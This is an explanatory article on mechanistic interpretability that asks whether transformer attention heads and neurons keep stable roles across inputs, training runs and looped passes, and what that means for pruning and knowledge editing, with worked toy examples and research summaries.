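# Whether transformer components have fixed roles, and what context-dependence means for pruning and editing

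## What are the components of a transformer, and what does it mean to say one has a role?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. It computes these scores through many layers of smaller components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the algorithms that trained networks run, often label these components by what they seem to do. For example, they may describe one attention head as copying names, another as attending to the previous word, and a group of neurons as storing the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome.

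How far such labels hold when the input changes matters in practice, because people rely on them, or on something close to them, when they delete parts of a model to make it cheaper to run or rewrite a fact it has learned. The answer depends on what the label means. Somebody who says that a head "copies names" may mean that the head computes one fixed function, that this function fits one short description, or that the head has the same effect on the answer wherever it operates. The first can be true while the other two are false. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the parts and the few tools researchers use to test them.

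### The parts

The network keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training, and every component after that adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and is simply the sum of the embedding and whatever earlier components have written. At the end, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits. A head in the tenth layer receives vectors that nine layers have already added to, so the vector for the word "bank" can be quite different in two sentences.

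An attention head moves information from one position to another. For position *i*, it gives a weight to each position up to and including *i*, puts the vectors it finds there through a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at *i*. In roughly the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output is

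$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The weights come from a second fixed matrix:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128, and the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The head's query-key (QK) circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends, and its output-value (OV) circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it writes when it attends there.

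The two halves are separable. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment for their simplified models, which have attention heads but no neurons. The model runs once while all the attention weights are recorded, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The separation also limits what a head can do, as they found in very small models. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when it does. That helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV half has no access to whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

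The other half of each layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector, passes the result through a simple non-linear function *g*, and so arrives at a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by that number:

$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

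Many recent models use gated MLPs, which calculate the scalar from two input vectors rather than one, but the output is still a scalar times a fixed vector. A neuron is therefore more rigid than a head, which can write vectors in many directions depending on where it attends and what information is there. Neurons can depend on context only through when they fire or what later components do with the vector.

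### The tools

To ablate a component is to switch it off and see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference text. Later components may rely on that average as if it were a constant, in which case zero ablation removes more than the information of interest. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation. This removes information that varies across the reference text, such as which name a head passes on, and keeps information that doesn't vary, such as the fact that the head passes on a name. Researchers still have to choose the reference text. Ablation can also understate a component's importance because later components sometimes partly compensate for its removal, which is called self-repair.

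Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run of a model with its output from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves one component's output from the Louvre run, substitutes it into the Colosseum run, lets everything after it recompute, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". This identifies components that carry the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching a component that registers only those facts will have no effect, even if the model needs that component. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that a patching result applies only to the prompts in the experiment.

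Direct logit attribution needs no intervention. The final stream is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, so multiplying one component's output by a token's unembedding vector shows how much that component added to the token's logit. Researchers usually measure the contribution to the "logit difference", the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, which cancels out anything that raises both equally. But most models rescale the stream just before the unembedding, so the exact size of one contribution depends on everything else in the sum. The method also measures only direct effects, so it misses an early head's effect on the answer when that head works by redirecting a later one.

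A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that carries out one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph of the model that recovers a substantial fraction of its performance on the task. What counts as the circuit therefore depends on how one draws the graph and scores the result. The standard example comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, and they traced the task, which they call indirect object identification, to 26 of them. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) then steer later heads away from the repeated name, and Name Mover heads attend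 to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit passes some of the tests Wang and colleagues set for it but fails the hardest ones.

### Three meanings of "role"

The labels in that circuit describe different things. "Previous Token", the label for another class of heads in the circuit, describes where a head attends. "Name Mover" describes what a head writes, and "S-Inhibition" describes a head's effect on other heads and, through them, on the answer. Each is a reasonable meaning of "role", and a single head can have a role in each sense, but it is a mistake to use evidence for one as evidence for another.

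Attention weights alone would not distinguish two kinds of head that Wang and colleagues found, Name Movers and Negative Name Movers. Both attend to names, but Name Movers copy the name they attend to, while Negative Name Movers lower its logit. The Name Movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To check what they write, the researchers multiplied the vectors at name positions by each head's OV matrix and counted how often the name was among the top five logits. It was there more than 95% of the time for the Name Movers, against less than 20% for an average head. For the two Negative Name Movers, the figure was 98% after the researchers flipped the sign of the OV matrices.

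A large attention weight can also mislead because the head may be moving almost no information. Elhage and colleagues point out that when nothing in the text matches what a head responds to, it often attends to a default token, and the vector it picks up there tends to be small. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) states more generally that attention indicates where information may travel, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction needs it.

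The effect of what a component writes also depends on the context. For example, a head that reliably copies names improves the model's prediction when the copied name is the right answer and worsens it otherwise.

### One head, two prompts

A toy example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Take a model with a single head, a residual stream of three dimensions, and four tokens:

| Token | First number (keys read this) | Second number (queries read this) | Third number (the OV half reads this) |
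|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| she | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| he | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The attention score between the last token and an earlier one is always the last token's second number times the earlier token's first number. The OV half always triples each token's third number and writes the attention-weighted sum of the results back into the third dimension. The logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Ben" is always the final value in the third dimension at the last position.

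When the input is "Anna Ben she", the scores are 2 for Anna, −1 for Ben and 0 for the pronoun itself. The softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. The weighted sum of the third numbers is 0.802, and three times that is 2.41, so the head favours "Anna" by 2.41 logits. Changing "she" to "he" changes the scores to −2, 1 and 0.

| | "Anna Ben she" | "Anna Ben he" |
|---|---|---|
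| Attention to Anna | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Attention to Ben | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the pronoun | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Effect on logit(Anna) − logit(Ben) | +2.41 | −2.01 |

The attention has moved from one name to the other, and the effect has changed in sign and size. The function is the same in both columns, and in this case a short description also covers both: the head copies the name that agrees with the pronoun.

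Whether the head *helps* depends on the task. If the task is to say whom the pronoun refers to, the right answer is Anna on the first prompt and Ben on the second, and the head helps on both. If the task is to repeat the first name in the prompt, the right answer is Anna on both, so the head helps by 2.41 on the first and hurts by 2.01 on the second. Its average effect on the right answer is then about +0.20, and a researcher who looked only at the average could easily conclude that the head has little effect on the task.

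The measured size of the head's effect also depends on the method, even on a single prompt. On "Anna Ben she", zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 2.41. Mean ablation, with these two prompts as the reference text, lowers it by 2.21. Patching in the head's output from "Anna Ben he" lowers it by 4.42. All three numbers are correct, because each compares the head's output with a different replacement. The choice of method matters in real models too. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports a panel of checks instead of one score, on the grounds that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

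### What fixed weights leave open

In an ordinary transformer, the weights don't change while the model runs, so every head and neuron is a fixed function of the vectors it receives. This is true both of components with a clear label and of those whose behaviour looks erratic, so we can't tell from the fixed weights whether a component has a fixed role.

One question is whether a single short description covers what a component does on all inputs. The description has to be short because a large enough table can completely describe any fixed function. Elhage and colleagues can write out exactly what a head does in their one-layer models, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for one OV circuit has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to grasp. Researchers call a component polysemantic when the best available description of it is a list of things with no evident connection,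 such as a neuron that responds to several unrelated things or a head that does several unrelated jobs. This judgement depends somewhat on who makes it, since a neuron that fires on whales, bats and dogs would seem polysemantic to somebody who lacks the concept of a mammal.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen by training tiny networks to compress made-up features into fewer dimensions. When a network had two dimensions for five features, and every feature was usually present in the input, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it represented additional features along overlapping directions, which caused some interference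 between them. Features that share units in this way can only be told apart by combinations of units.

Polysemanticity is an observed property of a unit, and superposition is one explanation for it. Suppose there are two neurons and only two features, where the first feature sets the neurons to (2, 1) and the second sets them to (1, 2). Both neurons fire for both features, so both look polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are no more features than neurons.

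The other question is whether a component's effect on the answer keeps its sign and size. The effect can vary with the input, as the toy head shows, and with the rest of the network. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 when patched. Researchers who reuse such a number to explain a circuit tend to assume that it would stay the same if a head upstream changed. Patching one component at a time generally cannot check this assumption. Checking it requires changing the upstream head, then comparing the logit difference when the later head's output is held at its original value with the logit difference when that output is replaced.

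Kadu and colleagues ran that comparison on the link from S-Inhibition heads to Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for this one link, though they treat the result as exploratory. The test also compares fixed outputs of the Name Mover, whereas when the model runs normally, changing the S-Inhibition heads alters where the Name Mover attends and therefore its output.

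Pruning and knowledge editing need different kinds of this stability. Pruning removes components or individual weights that seem to matter little on a sample of text, called the calibration data. It does not require a description of what a component does. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, researchers who compressed a translation model by removing heads only had to know which heads they could spare. But the effect of each removal must stay small on text outside the sample and after other components are removed. Knowledge editing changes weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. This works only if the weights that produce the answer to one phrasing of a question also produce it for other phrasings, and do little else that the edit would disturb.

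Before editing a model, researchers often use localisation, the search for the components in which a fact or an ability is said to reside. This assumes that the components found with one set of prompts will also be at work on the next set. Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that the search for circuits similarly assumes that each pairing of a model with a task has a single stable circuit.

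## Which attention heads behave the same way on every input?

The case for stable roles began with machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the encoders of transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. The encoder processes the English sentence, and its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. In each layer, a few heads contributed far more to the output than the rest, and most of these had a recognisable function.

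Some heads were "positional", meaning that their largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the token just before or just after the current one. Others were "syntactic" and attended to a word grammatically related to the current one, such as a verb's object. Objects often come at a typical distance from their verbs, so a head could score well by always attending that far ahead. Voita and colleagues therefore counted a head as syntactic only if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of the best fixed distance. In one English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the fixed distance. For finding a noun's adjective, the figures were 74% and 72%. One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In a model trained on subtitles, it picked out the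 rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one. When the researchers pruned heads, the positional and syntactic ones were removed last.

A head that meets the 90% criterion does nearly the same thing on every sentence. A head that attends mainly to the object for 78% of verbs is clearly specialised, but for the rest it attends mainly to something else, which its label doesn't identify.

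### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Language models that predict the next token can only attend backwards, and their version of the positional head is the previous-token head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how much attention each head in Pythia, a family of openly released models, gives to the preceding token. The heads' behaviour was "remarkably consistent across different stories" in a sample of ten English stories of about a thousand words each.

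Information about the previous token makes a second kind of head possible. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the induction head, which completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat", so the head predicts "sat" as the next word.

1. At the word "sat", a previous-token head attends to "cat" and writes into the residual stream that the token before this one was "cat".
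2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches positions where the preceding token was "cat". The position of "sat" now carries that information, so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit copies what it finds, which raises the logit of "sat".

The second head needs the output of the first, so a model with one layer cannot do this. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirms these two roles in small models trained on a simplified version of the task. Heads in the first layer learned to attend to the previous token and heads in the second layer to the token after the match, and the model's error dropped at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but follows the same principle.

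The rule applies whatever A and B are. To make sure of this, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. Memorised word pairs are no help there, so a head that still attends to the right token and makes it more likely must be using the repetition. Real heads meet the definition to varying degrees, but a distinct group does so far more than chance would produce. (Some of them also respond to looser matches than exact repetition.)

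Previous-token heads and induction heads are both good examples of stable roles. A previous-token head has the same attention pattern on every text, with the weight one step back. An induction head always follows the same rule, but its attention pattern changes from text to text because it depends on where the repetition is.

Whether a head appears stable depends on which features of the input the test considers. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged each head's attention by token type, recording how much it usually attends from one vocabulary item to another. Early in training, they could replace every head in three Pythia models with its average and leave the loss on real text essentially unchanged. This stops working around the time that induction appears. In trained models,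 the heads that depart furthest from their averages include the known induction-type heads, as one would expect, but also positional heads. A head that always attends one step back is perfectly regular, but it looks erratic when its attention is described only by which tokens are involved and not by their positions.

These textbook roles also account for a modest part of what heads do. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, on passages from novels. Of the attention that did not go to default tokens ("sinks"), 8.1% went to the previous token, and about a tenth went to induction, copying and some structural operations combined. Attention shares are weak evidence of importance, but they suggest that a theory of heads built from these examples would leave a lot out.

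Bayat Makou and colleagues assigned role labels from attention statistics and found that 77–87% of heads kept the same label from one sample of inputs to another. However, 35–63% of the heads in their models were sinks that mostly attended to the start of the text, and only 100 of 1,088 heads showed the standard induction pattern. Some of the stability presumably comes from heads that are mostly idle, which weakens the evidence for stable roles.

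### Freezing where a head attends

If a head's attention pattern is the same on every input, the model shouldn't need to compute it each time. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* by freezing the patterns of some heads partway through training. Their main model was small, with 124 million parameters, 144 heads and a context window of 4,096 tokens.

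They first needed a measure of how much a head's pattern changes. For each text, a head's attention weights form a table with one row for every position it attends from and one column for every position it attends to. If $A^{(n)}$ is the table for the *n*th text, $\bar{A}$ is the average over all *N* texts and *T* is the length of each text, the attention-variance score is

$$s = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\lVert A^{(n)} - \bar{A} \right\rVert_F^2$$

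where the double bars mean that one squares every entry in the table of differences and adds up the squares. A head with exactly the same pattern on every text scores zero. The average table is also the best fixed substitute, in the sense that no other table has a smaller expected squared error. The score therefore estimates how badly the best substitute would fit.

Halfway through training, Li and colleagues ran the model on 32 texts, chose the 36 heads (25%) with the lowest scores, and froze them by replacing each one's attention weights with a close approximation to their average. Training then continued as normal. Final perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 0.77% higher than in a model with ordinary attention throughout. Freezing half the heads raised it by 2.5%. In a model with a billion parameters, freezing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.51%.

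The choice of heads to freeze mattered. In a separate set of runs, freezing the lowest-scoring quarter worsened results by 0.66%, while freezing the same number of heads picked at random from each layer worsened them by 1.28%. The low-scoring heads also stayed largely the same during training. Of the 36 that Li and colleagues would have picked a quarter of the way through, 30 or 31 were still among the lowest 36 at the halfway point, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

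Only the attention weights are constant in these heads. A frozen head still averages vectors computed from the current text, so its output varies with the text. The experiment therefore shows that some heads don't need input-dependent attention, but not that their output or their effect on the answer is the same on every input.

The 0.77% increase is small largely because the model adapted after the heads were frozen. In one run, freezing a quarter of the heads halfway through training immediately raised perplexity by about 5%, and further training reduced the increase to 0.67%. When Li and colleagues froze the heads after training had finished, perplexity rose by 8.2%. The heads' patterns therefore varied enough that fixing them made the finished model worse.

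Another possibility is that these heads matter less. In the runs with random controls, deleting the same low-scoring heads worsened performance by 0.81%, only slightly more than the 0.66% from freezing them. But a frozen head can still be useful. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models to look up values paired with earlier keys, using eight pairs, and then tested them with 64. A model with frozen heads got 54% right, compared with 26–29% for ordinary attention and for models with heads removed.

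The heads that the score selects are very different from Voita's positional heads. They spread their attention widely, with only 19% of it on the most recent 64 tokens, against 41% for comparable heads that Li and colleagues left unchanged. This is partly because of how the score is calculated. Suppose a head puts all its weight on one token in half the texts and on another token in the other half. The average weight is 0.5 on each, and for one row of the table the squared differences add up to 0.5. Suppose a second head spreads its attention over 1,000 tokens, and each weight is 0.0005 on half the texts and 0.0015 on the other half. These weights vary by a factor of three, but the squared differences add up to only 0.00025. A low score can therefore mean only that a head spreads its attention widely. Li and colleagues tested for this by controlling for layer and for how spread out the attention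 was, and the score still predicted the immediate drop in performance from freezing a head, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

### Writing down what a head does

An average pattern is a fixed description of a head, but a crude one, and it cannot express a rule like induction. A program can. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, recorded how each head in several models attends on simple children's stories, then gave a summary to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a Python function that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. They scored each function by how far its predicted weights overlapped with the real ones:

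$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

$A$ is the real table of weights and $\hat{A}$ the predicted one, and identical tables score 100%. When Hayes and colleagues let each head use the best program written for any head in its model, the median score was as high as 70%. They then replaced the real attention weights in the running models with the programs' predictions, starting with the best-fitting heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average in the best case. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss.

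Hayes and colleagues conclude from the benchmarks that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. Their own control weakens this conclusion, because switching the same heads off did about as little damage as replacing them with programs, for up to about half the heads in GPT-2 small and a third in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Many of the best-fitting programs just attend to the first token, so for much of this range the programs were replacing heads that hardly affected the benchmark results.

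The perplexity results are better evidence. In GPT-2 small and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than switching them off, at every level tested. Programs of the wrong kind did far worse than both, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% with fewer than a tenth of the heads replaced. Removing a head that normally attends to the first token may do little harm, but making it attend elsewhere can evidently do a lot.

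For 96% of heads in GPT-2 small, the best-fitting program was one the language model had written for a different head. A short description that fits many heads moderately well may capture what they have in common but miss each head's particular function. A substantial fraction of heads scored below 60% even with their best program.

Programs of this sort describe the QK half of a head. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked on the OV half, and did so without running the model at all. Their method, MAPS, multiplies a head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other:

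$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

The entry of $M$ for a pair of tokens estimates how strongly the head promotes the second when it attends to the first. Elhage and colleagues could write out the same table for one-layer models, but it was too large to read. MAPS instead tests the table for specific relations. To find out whether a head maps countries to capitals, for example, Elhelo and Geva take a list of pairs such as France and Paris, and count how often the capital is among the tokens that the head promotes most for that country (the top ten in most of the models). They say that a head implements a relation if this happens for at least 15% of pairs.

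MAPS was tested on 20 relations in six models, and its scores, computed from the weights, generally agreed well with what heads wrote when the models ran. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation for countries and capitals was 0.85, and it didn't change when the country appeared in a sentence and the head could attend to the other words. Removing the heads that MAPS picked out for this relation reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, whereas removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changed. These heads clearly matter, but the same can't be said of many heads that are easy to freeze or replace with a program.

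To describe heads without a predefined list of relations, Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the tokens that each head transforms most strongly and the tokens it maps them to, and asked whether there was a pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. It did so for 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. Its answer on whether there was a pattern matched human judgement in 80% of cases.

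A head can count toward the 62% without having one fixed role. The 15% threshold is lenient, and many heads pass it for more than one relation. MAPS also assumes that a head receives something close to a token's original embedding, which is less plausible for heads in later layers. Above all, it leaves out where the head attends. A head may reliably turn "France" into "Paris" when it attends to "France", but attend to it only in some sentences. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the word appeared in context, and Elhelo and Geva suggest that a head may sometimes switch to a different operation.

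### The same heads, run several times

Some recent language models are looped, meaning they pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. The weights are identical on every pass but the input vectors change, so these models provide a natural test of whether heads have stable roles. A head could in principle attend to the previous token on the first pass and to a distant fact on the third.

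*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) tested whether attention heads behave the same way on each pass through the loop, using eight models from four families. It summarized each head in the loop's last layer with a fingerprint of eight statistics about where the head attends. It then divided how far a head's fingerprint moved between passes by how far apart the fingerprints of different heads were. This ratio is 0 if a head never changes and 1 if its changes are as large as the differences between heads. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, and in every model heads kept their identities far better than expected by chance.

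Even in the model with a ratio of 0.44, individual heads changed less than that ratio implies, because about half the movement was a drift that all the heads shared. Without the drift, the ratio fell to 0.24. In that model's family, the remaining movement was almost the same on every prompt, so it looks like a fixed adjustment for each pass rather than a response to the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that strong induction heads appear in both passes of a model that runs a block of eight layers twice.

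The result is fairly direct evidence that heads in language models can keep attending in the same way when their inputs change. However, the test covered only one layer per model, and an attention fingerprint would not show a change in a head's output. Fixed weights don't guarantee this consistency either, since earlier research on looped vision transformers found heads whose roles changed between passes.

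### Other kinds of stability

A head can behave the same way on every input and still have had a different role earlier in training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked which heads in OLMo-7B, an open model, helped produce facts such as the capital of Canada. Heads that contributed to all kinds of tokens in the test sentences mostly kept that role, but heads that contributed only to particular answers did not. Of the heads that had this answer-specific role at training step 200,000 or in the final model, at about step 650,000, only a fifth had it at both points.

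Stability within one model also does not carry over to another model with the same design and training data. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models many times from different random starting weights. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of another for the head with the most similar attention patterns. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity of the best match was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay, a training method that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more alike across runs.

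A role that appears in every training run can belong to different heads in different runs. Trott compared nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes and found that previous-token heads consistently emerged after about a thousand training steps, but their location varied from run to run. Someone who wants to prune or edit a newly trained model therefore has to find its heads again.

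## Can one attention head do several unrelated jobs?

A head labeled for what it does on one task can do something else on other text. It may have several unrelated jobs, only one of which the task required, or a single job that is broader than the label. Researchers have good examples of both, but for some heads they can't yet tell which is true.

Many of the examples come from HeadVis, a tool for looking at what one head does across a broad sample of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues used it in *HeadVis* (2026) to study four heads of Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5.

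### A head with three jobs

One of the four heads already had a label. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had studied how the same model breaks lines in text of a fixed width, for which it has to work out how wide the lines are. A "line-width" head in an early layer helps with this by attending from each newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw this head do three things:

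- **Newlines.** It attends from a newline to an earlier newline, as its label suggests.
- **Split years.** The model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits the years 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words.** The tokenizer also splits long words, such as "interpret" + "ability". The head often attends from the second piece to the first.

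These three behaviours covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at. To check whether the head processes them differently, they collected its query, key and output vectors for the pairs of tokens that gave the largest outputs. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, in the keys and in the outputs, so Luger and colleagues were fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

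In a test that changed only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The earlier examples had been consistent with a broader rule, that the head covers every year the tokenizer splits. Examples alone may not reveal the limits of a behaviour, even one with an obvious description.

By 2023, researchers knew of a head with several jobs. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". To find these heads from the weights, they took the embedding of each token in eight kinds of series, including numbers, months and letters, and passed it through the model's first MLP and then through the head's OV matrix. A head qualified if, for more than half of the tokens, it gave the successor a higher logit than any other member of the series.

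Gould and colleagues then measured the direct effect of the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B across 128 random passages of 512 tokens each. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the loss that the head removed. Some of the rest came from acronyms, as when the head helped to predict "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (", some from copying earlier tokens, and some from "greater-than" predictions, such as "third" after "first". Another 28.7% fitted none of these categories. Copying almost disappeared when they looked only at the cases where this head contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

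These categories are fairly loose. Gould and colleagues counted a case as copying if the right answer had occurred before and was among the five tokens the head attended to most, which can happen without the head copying anything. "Greater-than" may not be a separate job from succession either, since the head's OV matrix generally favours later members of a series over earlier ones. A prediction of "third" after "first" could be the same operation going too far along the series. Acronyms are harder to explain as succession, so they are the best evidence that this head has at least two jobs.

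The term "successor head" describes what a head writes, not where it attends. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched for successor heads by their attention patterns, on the assumption that they attend to the current token. The top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE put at least 78% of their attention on the current token, but the top candidate in Pythia 1B put 91% on the previous token. Pythia may have a different mechanism for succession, or the search may have picked out a previous-token head.

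### Why a head has room for several jobs

A neuron can only scale one fixed vector, so if it fires for both whales and tax law, a later component can distinguish the two only by also reading other neurons.

An attention head can write in as many independent directions as its internal width, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. Suppose a head writes (3, 0) when it links the two parts of a year and (0, 3) when it links two newlines. A later component that takes the dot product with (1, 0) gets 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it can read the information about years without interference from newlines. No other head is needed to separate the two jobs. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

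They add that a polysemantic neuron is in superposition by definition, because other neurons have to disambiguate it. This uses "superposition" more broadly than the earlier definition, under which two neurons that share two features are not in superposition. The contrast between heads and neurons holds under either definition.

The QK half can also hold several rules at once. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, worked this out with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and name them after the text on which they are active. If the stream at the current position is roughly $\sum_m a_m f_m$ and the stream at an earlier position is roughly $\sum_n b_n g_n$, where $f_m$ and $g_n$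 are features and $a_m$ and $b_n$ their strengths, then the attention score, before scaling, is roughly

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \left(f_m W_{QK}\, g_n^{\top}\right)$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the largest terms explain why the head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. They used it on a prompt that contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sue". Part of the attention to "Sue" came from a match between "Mary" and "token after Mary". Another part came from a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little, so two separate rules were operating at once.

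Two jobs can share a head only to a limited extent. If the head attends to the same token for both, it has to write the same vector, up to scale, as when it attends to "keep" in both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The line-width head largely avoids this because it attends to different tokens for its different jobs: a newline, a "1" or the first piece of a word. A head's attention weights at each position also add up to one, so two jobs at the same position have to share them.

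A job may also be spread over several heads, so that no single head has a clean description. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer, built from learned features that each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a layer's query and key matrices into parts and found none confined to a single head, but treats this as only weak evidence of distributed computation. In small models trained on a task with a known exact solution, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that individual heads can look uninterpretable while the heads together carry out the predicted computation. Luger and colleagues suspect that the same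 happens in real language models but know of no confirmed example.

### Labels that were too narrow

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is called a Negative Name Mover because it lowers the logit of the right name in the indirect-object task. It is hard to see from that task alone why a model would have such a head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation by describing the head's behavior more generally. If earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the token that earlier layers predict happens to be the right answer, so the head makes the right answer less likely.

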